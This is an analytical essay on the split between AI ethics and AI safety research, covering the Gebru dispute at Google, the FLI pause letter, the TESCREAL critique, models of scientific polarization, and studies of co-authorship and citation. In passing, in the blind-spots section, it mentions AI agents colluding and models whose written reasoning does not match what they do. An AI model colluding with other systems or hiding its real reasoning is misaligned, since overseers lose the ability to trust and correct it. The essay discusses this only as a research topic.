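- Researchers who work on ever-larger models are not working on systems that might understand language or learn from small, well-chosen data sets.
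- People mistake fluent output for understanding. In 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and the police arrested him.

The third risk was a direct criticism of both AI's research agenda and Google's. Language models have since become far more capable than it implied, so the argument against size now looks weak. The complaint about training data has held up better, since companies still publish little about the data they use.

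In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru sent a six-page response asking how she could revise the paper. She then offered to remove her own name if Google would identify the reviewers to her and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. In a separate email to a list of women colleagues, she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, because parts of that second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

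Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, told staff that the company had accepted her resignation and that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", according to Fortune (2020). He said the paper left out recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that reviewers were given only a day to read it. Google later said that managers had explained so little because they feared Gebru would spread their comments around the company.

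Gebru says Google fired her. By her account, anonymous managers blocked the paper after it had passed internal review. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Google had previously "watered down" her team's results. She blamed racism, sexism and censorship, though she doubted that the paper alone explained what had happened.

Dean had a point about energy. In 2021 he and other Google researchers calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was almost 90 times too high. But a missing reference normally leads to a revision. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said internal reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The conference accepted the paper.

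Trust had been wearing away for two years. Gebru and Mitchell had repeatedly complained to Dean and others about how Google treated women. A Google employee told Simonite that Gebru's manner made some colleagues avoid her or certain technical topics, for fear of arguments about race and gender. Gebru agrees that one such dispute became heated but says it was productive because it drew attention to what women at Google had experienced. Simonite could not establish who had stopped the paper or why. Some people he spoke to suspected a commercial motive, and others suspected a turf battle with Google's other "responsible AI" teams.

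The effects on research at Google are easier to see, whatever one thinks of how Gebru or her managers behaved. In February 2021 the company fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she had raised concerns about race and gender equity. Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive and required more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive projects. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on a different paper about language models, complained that company lawyers had made changes that played down the problems the paper reported.

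Some researchers outside Google distanced themselves from the company. The organisers of the fairness conference dropped it as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant.

On 2 December 2021, a year after losing her job, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). It began with $3.7 million, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center as funders.

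Early on, DAIR's researchers used satellite images to study racial segregation in South African neighbourhoods. Gebru's doctoral thesis had used street photographs to estimate who lived in American neighbourhoods, so she already had an interest in the subject and much of the method. The dispute mainly changed who paid for such work and who could stop it. DAIR later studied the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content for technology companies, which would have been awkward to do from inside such a company.

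No safety researcher was a party to the dispute, so it can't by itself explain why the two fields fell out.

### The letter asking for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Thousands of people, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, signed its open letter. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (Daily Nous, 2023) includes passages asking whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them. FLI cited "Stochastic Parrots" among the research supporting the letter.

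Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major answered within days. They agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as marking AI-generated material so people can recognise it, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They also called longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral priorities, a dangerous ideology.

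Some objections concerned who was behind the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter promoted priorities that benefit FLI's supporters, and that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation had given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. He said that citing researchers in support of one sentence did not imply they endorsed the whole letter.

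The four had reason to be angry that FLI had used this paper, since Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs in the conflict around it at Google. But the disagreement over substance didn't depend on that conflict, because people with no part in it objected to the letter on similar grounds. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), published before the four replied, summarises the view of the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They thought FLI was concentrating on speculative threats and offering nothing against misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data.

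The two sides also agreed on more than their tone suggested. FLI had written that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a view close to Gebru's own. No laboratory paused, and neither statement led to a new research programme.

That May, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis joined Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). Safety researchers and the heads of the companies now seemed to many in AI ethics to be on the same side. In August, Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR wrote in Scientific American that corporate laboratories were using "pseudoscientific research reports" about existential risk to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

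### The TESCREAL article

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, went on to attack the ideas behind AI safety as well as its priorities. They had coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four share a hope that technology will let people far exceed their present limits. Rationalism here means the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. These two movements and longtermism have supplied AI safety with many of its researchers and donors.

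In April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's article *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that the movements the acronym names, including effective altruism and longtermism, share members and ideas and gave rise to the wish to build AGI. They trace the values behind that wish to British and American eugenics. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also argue that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

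The article also argues that nobody can properly test whether AGI is safe, because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. Engineers can test a system built for one purpose, such as reading X-rays. This argument doesn't depend on eugenics, and it appears in the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted.

Defenders of the movements answered that Gebru and Torres had treated loosely related ideas as a single creed. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI development, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Many people also worry about AI without wanting to colonise space or enhance humans. Some AI ethics researchers likewise warned that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risked making their target look more uniform than it was. The movements' defenders also said that the real disagreement was factual, because anyone who thought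 AI might kill everybody within thirty years would worry about it, whether or not they were longtermists.

The history doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Galton, whose law of heredity the biometricians used, founded eugenics, but he also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which is still sound. The argument about testing is stronger, and safety researchers can answer it only in part. They can test a model for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, but passing those tests doesn't show that the model is safe in every use.

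Torres had personal reasons for feeling strongly, having left longtermism convinced that it was harmful and then received threats and harassment. Safety researchers saw the article as turning a dispute about priorities into an accusation about their character. It gave critics a label but doesn't seem to have redirected much research.

The open hostility hardly appears in research papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score about 3,500 ethics and safety papers on how directly they addressed the other field and how far they combined its ideas with their own. Only 32 were openly confrontational, and ethics papers were more likely to be so than safety papers. About 95 percent hardly engaged with the other field, which need not reflect ill will, since a paper may simply be about something else.

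### A triangle of friends and enemies

Structural balance is a theory of how friendships and hostilities affect one another. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed it in the 1940s, and Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary put it into mathematical form in 1956. Among three people or groups, each friendly tie counts as +1 and each hostile tie as −1. If the product of the three numbers is positive, the triangle is stable. If it is negative, as when a person's two best friends can't stand each other, somebody is under pressure to change a tie.

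| Ethics researchers and companies | Safety researchers and companies | Ethics and safety researchers | Product | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | Yes |
| − | + | + | − | No |
| − | + | − | + | Yes |
| − | − | + | + | Yes |
| − | − | − | − | No |

The top row roughly describes 2019, although the ethics and safety researchers it labels "friendly" mostly ignored each other. After the Google dispute, many ethics researchers turned against the companies, which made the triangle unstable, as in the second row. It would have become stable again if ethics researchers had made up with the companies, safety researchers had broken with the companies, or ethics researchers had turned against safety researchers.

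The theory doesn't predict which of these will happen. The tie between the two research communities was probably the easiest to break, because few people's salaries depended on it.

The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *e* be the tie between ethics researchers and companies, *s* the tie between safety researchers and companies, and *x* the tie between the two groups of researchers, with +1 for a friendly tie and −1 for a hostile one. The three ties are balanced when *e* × *s* × *x* = +1, so if *e* is −1, *x* must be the opposite of *s*. An ethics researcher who distrusts the companies should therefore be hostile to safety researchers (*x* = −1) if they seem to be the companies' friends (*s* = +1), and friendly towards them (*x* = +1) if they seem to be the companies' critics (*s* = −1).

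The prediction depends on what ethics researchers believe about *s*. In 2023 they could see that companies employed safety researchers, that Musk had funded FLI, and that Altman had signed the extinction statement. They were less likely to know how much Amodei distrusted Altman, or that some safety researchers wanted to shut the laboratories down. *How to engage with AI 4 social justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses puzzlement at growing hostility from people who seemed like natural allies. These people look like allies if *s* is −1 and opponents if it is +1.

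Not everyone in the two camps was hostile to the other side. In 2023, scholars connected with FAccT, the fairness conference, published a statement on AI harms and policy. Gebru signed it, and so did Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Manheim of the Technion in Israel, who both work on AI safety. Ties between ethics researchers and companies weren't all hostile either, since Mitchell went to work for Hugging Face, an AI company.

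The other awkward case is a statement that FLI published in October 2025. FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work, until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bannon and Rice are political opponents, so the triangle they form with FLI has a negative product. It is less surprising that both signed given that people can sign a one-sentence statement without having to work together afterwards.

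The heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign. The statement therefore showed a prominent safety organisation opposing what those companies were trying to build, so *s* was now negative for at least part of the safety community. According to the theory, ethics researchers who disliked the companies should have become friendlier to that part. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a persistent divide in 2026. Perhaps grudges fade slowly, or perhaps the two groups disagree for reasons unrelated to the companies.

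The sociologist James Davis had proposed a looser version of the theory in 1967, in which three mutually hostile groups are also stable. His version fits the later events better, and studies of online networks have tended to support it. But once *e* and *s* are both negative, *x* can be positive or negative in his version, so it no longer predicts whether the two communities will be friends.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

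Ethics researchers have often argued that safety researchers draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. They say the public, lawmakers and funders can deal with only so many problems at once, and dramatic warnings about extinction take up much of their attention. Companies benefit, because a law about future superintelligence costs them little today and the warnings make their products sound powerful. Campaigners for emissions cuts once objected to climate adaptation on similar grounds.

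*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether people who hear about extinction worry less about other harms. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

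The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Emma Hoes concluded that discussing distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

Safety researchers welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, complains that Hoes called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result, and points out that any bias she had would have worked against her finding. Campaigners may do better by talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who come from advocacy and policy organisations, tested messages and found that people responded more to threats such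 as job losses and damage to mental health than to extinction.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, but they measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, participants could rate both kinds of risk as very serious, whereas a funder with a fixed budget who gives more to one field has less left for the other.

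Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on AI research, including $4 million on fairness. If warnings about extinction persuade it to cut fairness's share from 40 to 25 percent, fairness research loses $1.5 million, even if the board is as worried about bias as before. But if the warnings also persuade the foundation to raise its AI budget to $16 million, fairness research still gets $4 million. The real effect depends on what funders would have done without the warnings. Many safety donors came to AI because of catastrophic risk, and would probably otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, not on fairness.

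Researchers and lawmakers also have limited time, which the experiments didn't measure. There is some evidence from Europe, where members of the European Parliament drafting the EU's AI law responded to the pause letter in April 2023 with a letter of their own. They disagreed with some of FLI's more alarming claims but shared the sense of urgency, and their law dealt largely with present uses of AI. In that case, the warnings about the future may have helped the regulation of present harms, though the law was already well under way.

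### Substance, power or temper

Ethics researchers have a strong case that the division is about power. The facts that support it would be the same if Tegmark were more polite or Gebru calmer. The same few companies build the largest models, employ many of the people who study their dangers, and can block a paper, as Google tried to do. Donors who made their money in technology fund much of the remaining research. Gebru wants the people whom AI affects most to have a say from the beginning, but they are rarely included when safety researchers and company heads sign statements. Torres adds, in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that longtermists helped to create the danger by promoting AGI as humanity's salvation until billionaires paid for it. The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic give this some support, since people who feared AI founded both companies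 and both sped up the race to build it.

Safety researchers argue that some AI failures may be impossible to correct afterwards. In 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial software for detecting the gender of a face was nearly perfect for white men and often wrong for Black women. IBM and Microsoft responded with apologetic statements, and a company can retrain such software. But people who lost control of a much more capable system might not get a second attempt, so safety researchers want the research done before such a system exists. They argue that even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. They also point out that the most advanced models are inside the companies, so researchers who refuse to work there may not be able to study them.

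Ethics researchers reply that nobody knows how to measure that 1 percent risk, and that an invented disaster, if it is big enough, can outweigh any number of real victims. Safety researchers answer that ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure means treating it as zero. Both are serious positions about evidence, and people held them before Google and Gebru fell out.

The quarrels seem to have affected who worked together more than what they studied. The best-known members of both camps spent the spring of 2023 arguing over a footnote, although both sides wanted AI-generated material marked and did not trust technology executives to make the big decisions. They could have campaigned together on both points without agreeing about whether AI could cause human extinction.

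## Distrust between camps, and the questions that neither studies

A few well-known people made the public attacks of 2023, while thousands of others published on AI ethics or AI safety without attacking anyone. These researchers might still keep the two fields apart if they gave little weight to results from people they disagreed with. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show how such distrust can permanently divide a scientific community, even if all its members are honest and see the same evidence.

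O'Connor and Weatherall describe distrust between two camps over Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Most doctors think a short course of antibiotics clears it. A minority think the infection can persist and needs months of treatment, and they point to experiments in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Randomised trials have found no benefit from long courses. Both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same studies. But by O'Connor and Weatherall's account, each side discounts the other's results because the majority regard the minority as quacks and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry.

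### How distrust can divide people who share their evidence

The model can be told as a story about doctors. Treatment A works half the time, and everyone knows this. Treatment B is new, and it works either somewhat more often than A or somewhat less often. In fact it is better. Each doctor has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the doctor thinks it is that B is better. The credences start out random, and then each round has three steps:

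1. Doctors with a credence above 0.5 give B to a fixed number of patients. The others give A, which teaches nobody anything new.
2. All the doctors tell one another their results.
3. Each doctor updates, giving less weight to a colleague's report the further apart their credences are.

If the doctors trusted each other fully, they would always end up agreeing, usually on B. (They would sometimes agree on A, because early bad luck can put everyone off testing B.)

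To include distrust, O'Connor and Weatherall use Jeffrey's rule, which is a way of updating on evidence that might be wrong. Suppose Ian reports a result, E, to Jill. If H is the hypothesis that B is better, and q is Jill's confidence in the report, her new credence is

P(H given E) × q + P(H given not-E) × (1 − q).

They set q = 1 − t × (1 − P(E)), where P(E) is how likely Jill thought the result was beforehand. The number t is the difference between the two doctors' credences multiplied by a constant, m, up to a maximum of 1. A higher m means that distrust grows faster with disagreement. Putting q into the rule and simplifying gives

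new credence = (1 − t) × the credence she would have with full trust + t × her old credence.

So t is the fraction of the evidence that Jill ignores.

In an example with m = 2, B cures 60 percent of patients if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse. Ian's credence that B is better starts at 0.6, and Jill's at 0.3. Ian treats ten patients and seven recover, which is about five times as likely if B is better than if it is worse. His credence rises to 0.88. If Jill fully trusted his result, hers would rise to 0.68. But they started 0.3 apart, so t is 0.6 and she moves only 40 percent of the way, to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown to 0.43.

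| Jill's starting credence | After Ian's result, with full trust | After Ian's result, with distrust | Gap between her and Ian | Share of his next result she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.61 | none |

If Ian gets seven recoveries again, the Jill who began at 0.3 just passes 0.5 and starts trying B herself. The Jill who began at 0.2 now ignores Ian completely. She doesn't test B either, so she stays at 0.27 unless a run of bad results brings his belief closer to hers.

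Lasting division is possible only if m is greater than 1. At m = 1, even the most opposed doctors influence each other a little, and they eventually agree, though this takes two or three times as long as with full trust. At m = 1.1, a doctor with a credence of 0.04 permanently ignores one at 0.99.

O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model with 2 to 20 people, many values of m and various success rates. Half the runs ended in lasting division, 40 percent in agreement on B and 10 percent in agreement on A. They warn against taking these percentages seriously, because the results depend on the settings they chose. The more distrustful the community, the more of its members ended up wrong. In a harsher version, where people treated a distrusted colleague's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite, usually even more ended up wrong.

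In the model, larger communities were slightly more likely to divide, because they were more likely to include somebody who held out. The model therefore gives no reason to think small fields are especially prone to this kind of division.

The model also leaves out a great deal, including careers, editors and grudges, and distrust in it depends only on differences of opinion. It assumes that everyone is equally competent and honest, so ignoring a colleague is always a mistake. In real life it can be wise to ignore some research, as O'Connor and Weatherall point out with the example of studies that tobacco companies paid for. Jill's final beliefs can also depend on the order in which she receives reports, which would not happen if she were perfectly rational.

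The biggest difference from AI research is that the doctors agree on the question and on what counts as a cure. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety often disagree about which question to ask, and even when they fully trust each other's numbers, they can disagree about how to interpret them.

A later version of the model, in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018), covers several questions at once. People in it decide whom to trust by how much they agree across all the questions, and their opinions on unrelated questions become correlated. This might help explain why an AI researcher's opinion about extinction often seems to go with an opinion about whether language models understand anything, though that is my own extrapolation. Weatherall and O'Connor call their work "how possibly" modelling. It shows that distrust can create factions whose members share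 no ideology, but not that any particular faction arose this way.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for the two camps in lists of co-authors. From 102,329 papers published since 2020 at twelve conferences, they kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

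They classed a paper as safety if it matched only safety terms, as ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and as mixed if it matched both. To classify an author, they added up the matches from all of that person's papers.

Roytburg and Miller report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp, a measure called homophily. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen one another at random, the figure would have been about 51 percent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this is hard to reconcile with their own count of authors.

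| | Safety | Ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (47%) | 7,264 (35%) | 3,792 (18%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

If half the people in the network are mixed, links between pure authors can hardly make up 83 percent of the total. Two other figures suggest how the 83 percent was calculated. According to Roytburg and Miller, 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' were within their own camp. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the camps lowers each camp's percentage but counts only once in the total. Out of 1,000 links, 469 within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between them would give all three percentages, leaving no links that involve mixed authors.

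That leaves no room for links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these authors out of the calculation or to have assigned each to the nearer camp, but their description of the method doesn't make clear which. If they left them out, the 83.1 percent figure covers only the less mixed half of the network. If they assigned them to camps, many of the collaborations counted as "within safety" involve people who also publish on ethics.

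However, many authors counted as mixed may not really be mixed, because a single term from the other list is enough, and the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". About 9 percent of papers are mixed. If each paper by a fairness researcher had that chance of matching a stray safety term, the researcher would have a 39 percent chance of counting as mixed after five papers. This would also explain why the mixed share rises from 18 percent of all authors to 51 percent of those with two or more papers.

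In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the terms picked out 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, with false-positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers and agreed closely with two human annotators, but keyword counts still determined which camp each paper and author belonged to. So there are probably two camps, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

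### A few people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. They write in their summary that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections, but their detailed results are for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the chains, and the best-connected 1 percent, about 46 people, were on 58 percent.

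This sounds fragile, but most of it has little to do with the division between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 percent were still on 86.4 percent of the chains. A network in which a few prolific people write with very many others will usually look like this. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 AI safety papers by social science doctoral students, describes something similar inside a single camp. Fewer than 10 percent of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 percent of the quarter who did most to connect everyone else. (Commenters objected that 200 papers was too few.)

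Homophily rose modestly when Roytburg and Miller removed leading authors, to 85.8 percent without the 100 best-connected people and 90.7 percent without the top 400. The share of chains running through the top 1 percent fell to zero after they removed the first 100, but it also fell to zero when the labels were shuffled, presumably because those 100 people included nearly everyone in the top 1 percent.

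The camps also look less distant by another of their measures. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. Such chains connected 23.6 percent of pairs within safety but only 15.0 percent within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

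### Papers that ignore the other field

People can learn from work by researchers they never meet, so co-authorship isn't the only thing to measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on discussing the other field and on combining the two fields' ideas, and counted 3 or more as high.

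| | Combines the fields' ideas little | Combines them a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the other field little | Disengaged: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Coexisting: 72 papers |
| Discusses the other field a lot | Confronting: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |

(They could not get the full text of the other 19.)

A coexisting paper might mention both safety and ethical problems without discussing where the two fields disagree. In a bridging paper, researchers might use a safety technique, such as a reward model, to study an ethical question, such as whose values an AI system should follow.

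About 1.5 percent of ethics papers confronted AI safety, for instance by arguing that talk of losing control assumes abilities that deployed systems often lack. Only 0.3 percent of safety papers confronted AI ethics. Safety papers more often coexisted with the other field (2.7 against 1.4 percent) or bridged the two (2.1 against 1.2 percent). But 60 percent of safety papers and 75 percent of ethics papers never referred to the other field.

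This may mean that safety researchers are friendlier, but they also have less to complain about. Theirs is the field that companies hire for, and it is easier to be polite about a rival that isn't taking your funding. A passing reference also takes little effort, and most of the safety papers that mentioned ethics did so too briefly to count as engaged.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the language model, GPT-6 Luna. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group, and 100 picked at random from the rest. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for discussing the other field and 0.38 for combining ideas, which is only fair to moderate agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever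 they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced the human scores.

The check also covered the smallest share of the papers that the model labeled disengaged, which make up most of the total. If 2 percent of those were bridging papers, the model missed about 67, more than the 59 it found. A random sample of 100 papers labeled disengaged would include none of the missed ones about 13 percent of the time. But even if the model missed twice as many bridging papers as it found, more than nine in ten of all the papers would be disengaged.

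We don't know how unusual that silence is, because neither pair of researchers compared safety and ethics with two other neighbouring fields that have no history of conflict.

### The blind spots

A blind spot is a question within a field's subject that goes unstudied because of how the field is divided. Papers that try to join the two sides are a good place to look for one, because even researchers willing to cross over may leave whole subjects out.

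The clearest gap there is technical robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working properly when someone attacks it or its inputs change. About 20 percent of disengaged papers deal with it. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 bridging papers would too, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found none among them or among the 32 confronting papers.

The gap matters because a safeguard that serves one field's aims can harm the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A safety team that didn't measure fairness could therefore protect a system against attack without noticing that it had made the system less fair.

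Some people do study such conflicts. In 2021 Han Xu and colleagues showed, at a general machine-learning conference, that training an image classifier to resist attack can widen the differences in its accuracy across kinds of image. But the researchers who discuss how safety and ethics fit together don't seem to be working on these conflicts.

Ethics researchers use participatory methods to involve the people a system affects, for example by asking benefit claimants to help decide what an automated welfare system may do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found these methods almost entirely absent from AI safety research. Safety researchers do collect many human judgments, as when they train models on people's preferences between two answers, but they usually choose the questions themselves and hire the people who answer them.

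That finding depends partly on how one sorts the papers. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. Safety researchers had founded Anthropic, and the project was a participatory version of constitutional AI. But the paper appeared at FAccT, so a study that defines ethics papers by their conference would count it as ethics.

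Both fields have done little work on a third subject, the risks of many AI systems working together. The systems might collude, or all fail at once because they share a component, even if each is safe on its own. Only six of the 163 papers that were not disengaged dealt with this. The two fields' concerns are easy to combine here, since safety researchers worry about groups of AI agents and ethics researchers worry about many decisions depending on the same few models.

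For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

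Some of this follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions, which they acknowledge are their main design decision. They assigned each paper to exactly one field, and defined AI ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and AI safety as research on highly capable systems, misuse and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics, even if it also dealt with safety. But the definitions don't explain why so few papers on, say, filtering harmful requests tested whether the filter worked equally well for different groups of users.

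The omission extends to company policy. Silva and Oduro note that most of the leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Silva and Oduro trace this to the history of AI safety, drawing on Gebru and Torres's argument about eugenics. A simpler explanation is that companies wrote these frameworks for rare disasters and left discrimination to other teams, though the division would still determine what gets tested.

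AI ethics research also has gaps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers had not widely adopted the newer methods for tracing how a language model produces an answer. An ethics researcher could use these methods to study why a model treats two job applicants differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that work on colluding agents, or on models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they do, appeared mostly in safety papers.

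### Rediscovery without citation

Separate communities may also duplicate each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that safety and ethics researchers could "rediscover" each other's ideas without citing them, but they do not count how often this happens. The best-documented example comes from interpretability, though it involves two communities other than the ethics and safety camps.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups came to study the inside of language models. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were doing this by 2016. They had their own workshop by 2018 and a section of the field's main conference by 2020. That year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began to call his work on image networks "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from the usual method for images, which highlighted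 the pixels that mattered most to an answer. In 2021, after he and others had moved to Anthropic, they turned to language models, and many newcomers from AI safety followed them.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers did not engage with the existing community, and they often reinvented its methods and rediscovered its findings. The reading lists in popular beginners' guides started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a new researcher might never learn about earlier work.

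Researchers who hadn't read the older papers on probing had to relearn what those papers taught. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the network seems to represent that property. But around 2018 and 2019, researchers found that poorly designed experiments could appear to get more information from random numbers than from a trained network, because the probe was learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. They responded by adding comparisons with random data and by changing the network's activity to see whether its output changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that many of the same criticisms apply to newer tools, including the extra networks that Anthropic uses to find features.

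Some of the newcomers' work was new. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with explaining how pairs of components work together, where earlier studies had looked at single components, and say that this excited the older community. Both writers come from that community, so they have a stake in who gets credit for its ideas.

In "Mechanistic?", Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe attribute the confusion over the word to a historical accident rather than a feud, in which people from one branch of AI moved into another without knowing its literature. Money and prestige then drew the groups closer, as established researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Any resentment seems to have come after the separation.

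### Conflict, training, venues or funding

In the interpretability case, the two groups studied the same models with similar methods and had no famous quarrel, yet they still failed to cite each other. Ethics and safety researchers have less in common, so the silence between them could also have arisen without a quarrel.

The papers' contents also suggest that hostility isn't what kept technical robustness out of joint work. If it were, the friendly papers should include more robustness work than the hostile ones, but neither group includes any. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers' arguments into 15 themes and found a significant difference between bridging, coexisting and confronting papers on only one. All three groups wrote a lot about values and governance and little about engineering. Researchers' training explains this better than hostility does. A philosopher who wants to connect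 the two fields can write about whose values a model should follow but can't easily run an attack on it, and few engineers know how to interview the people a system affects.

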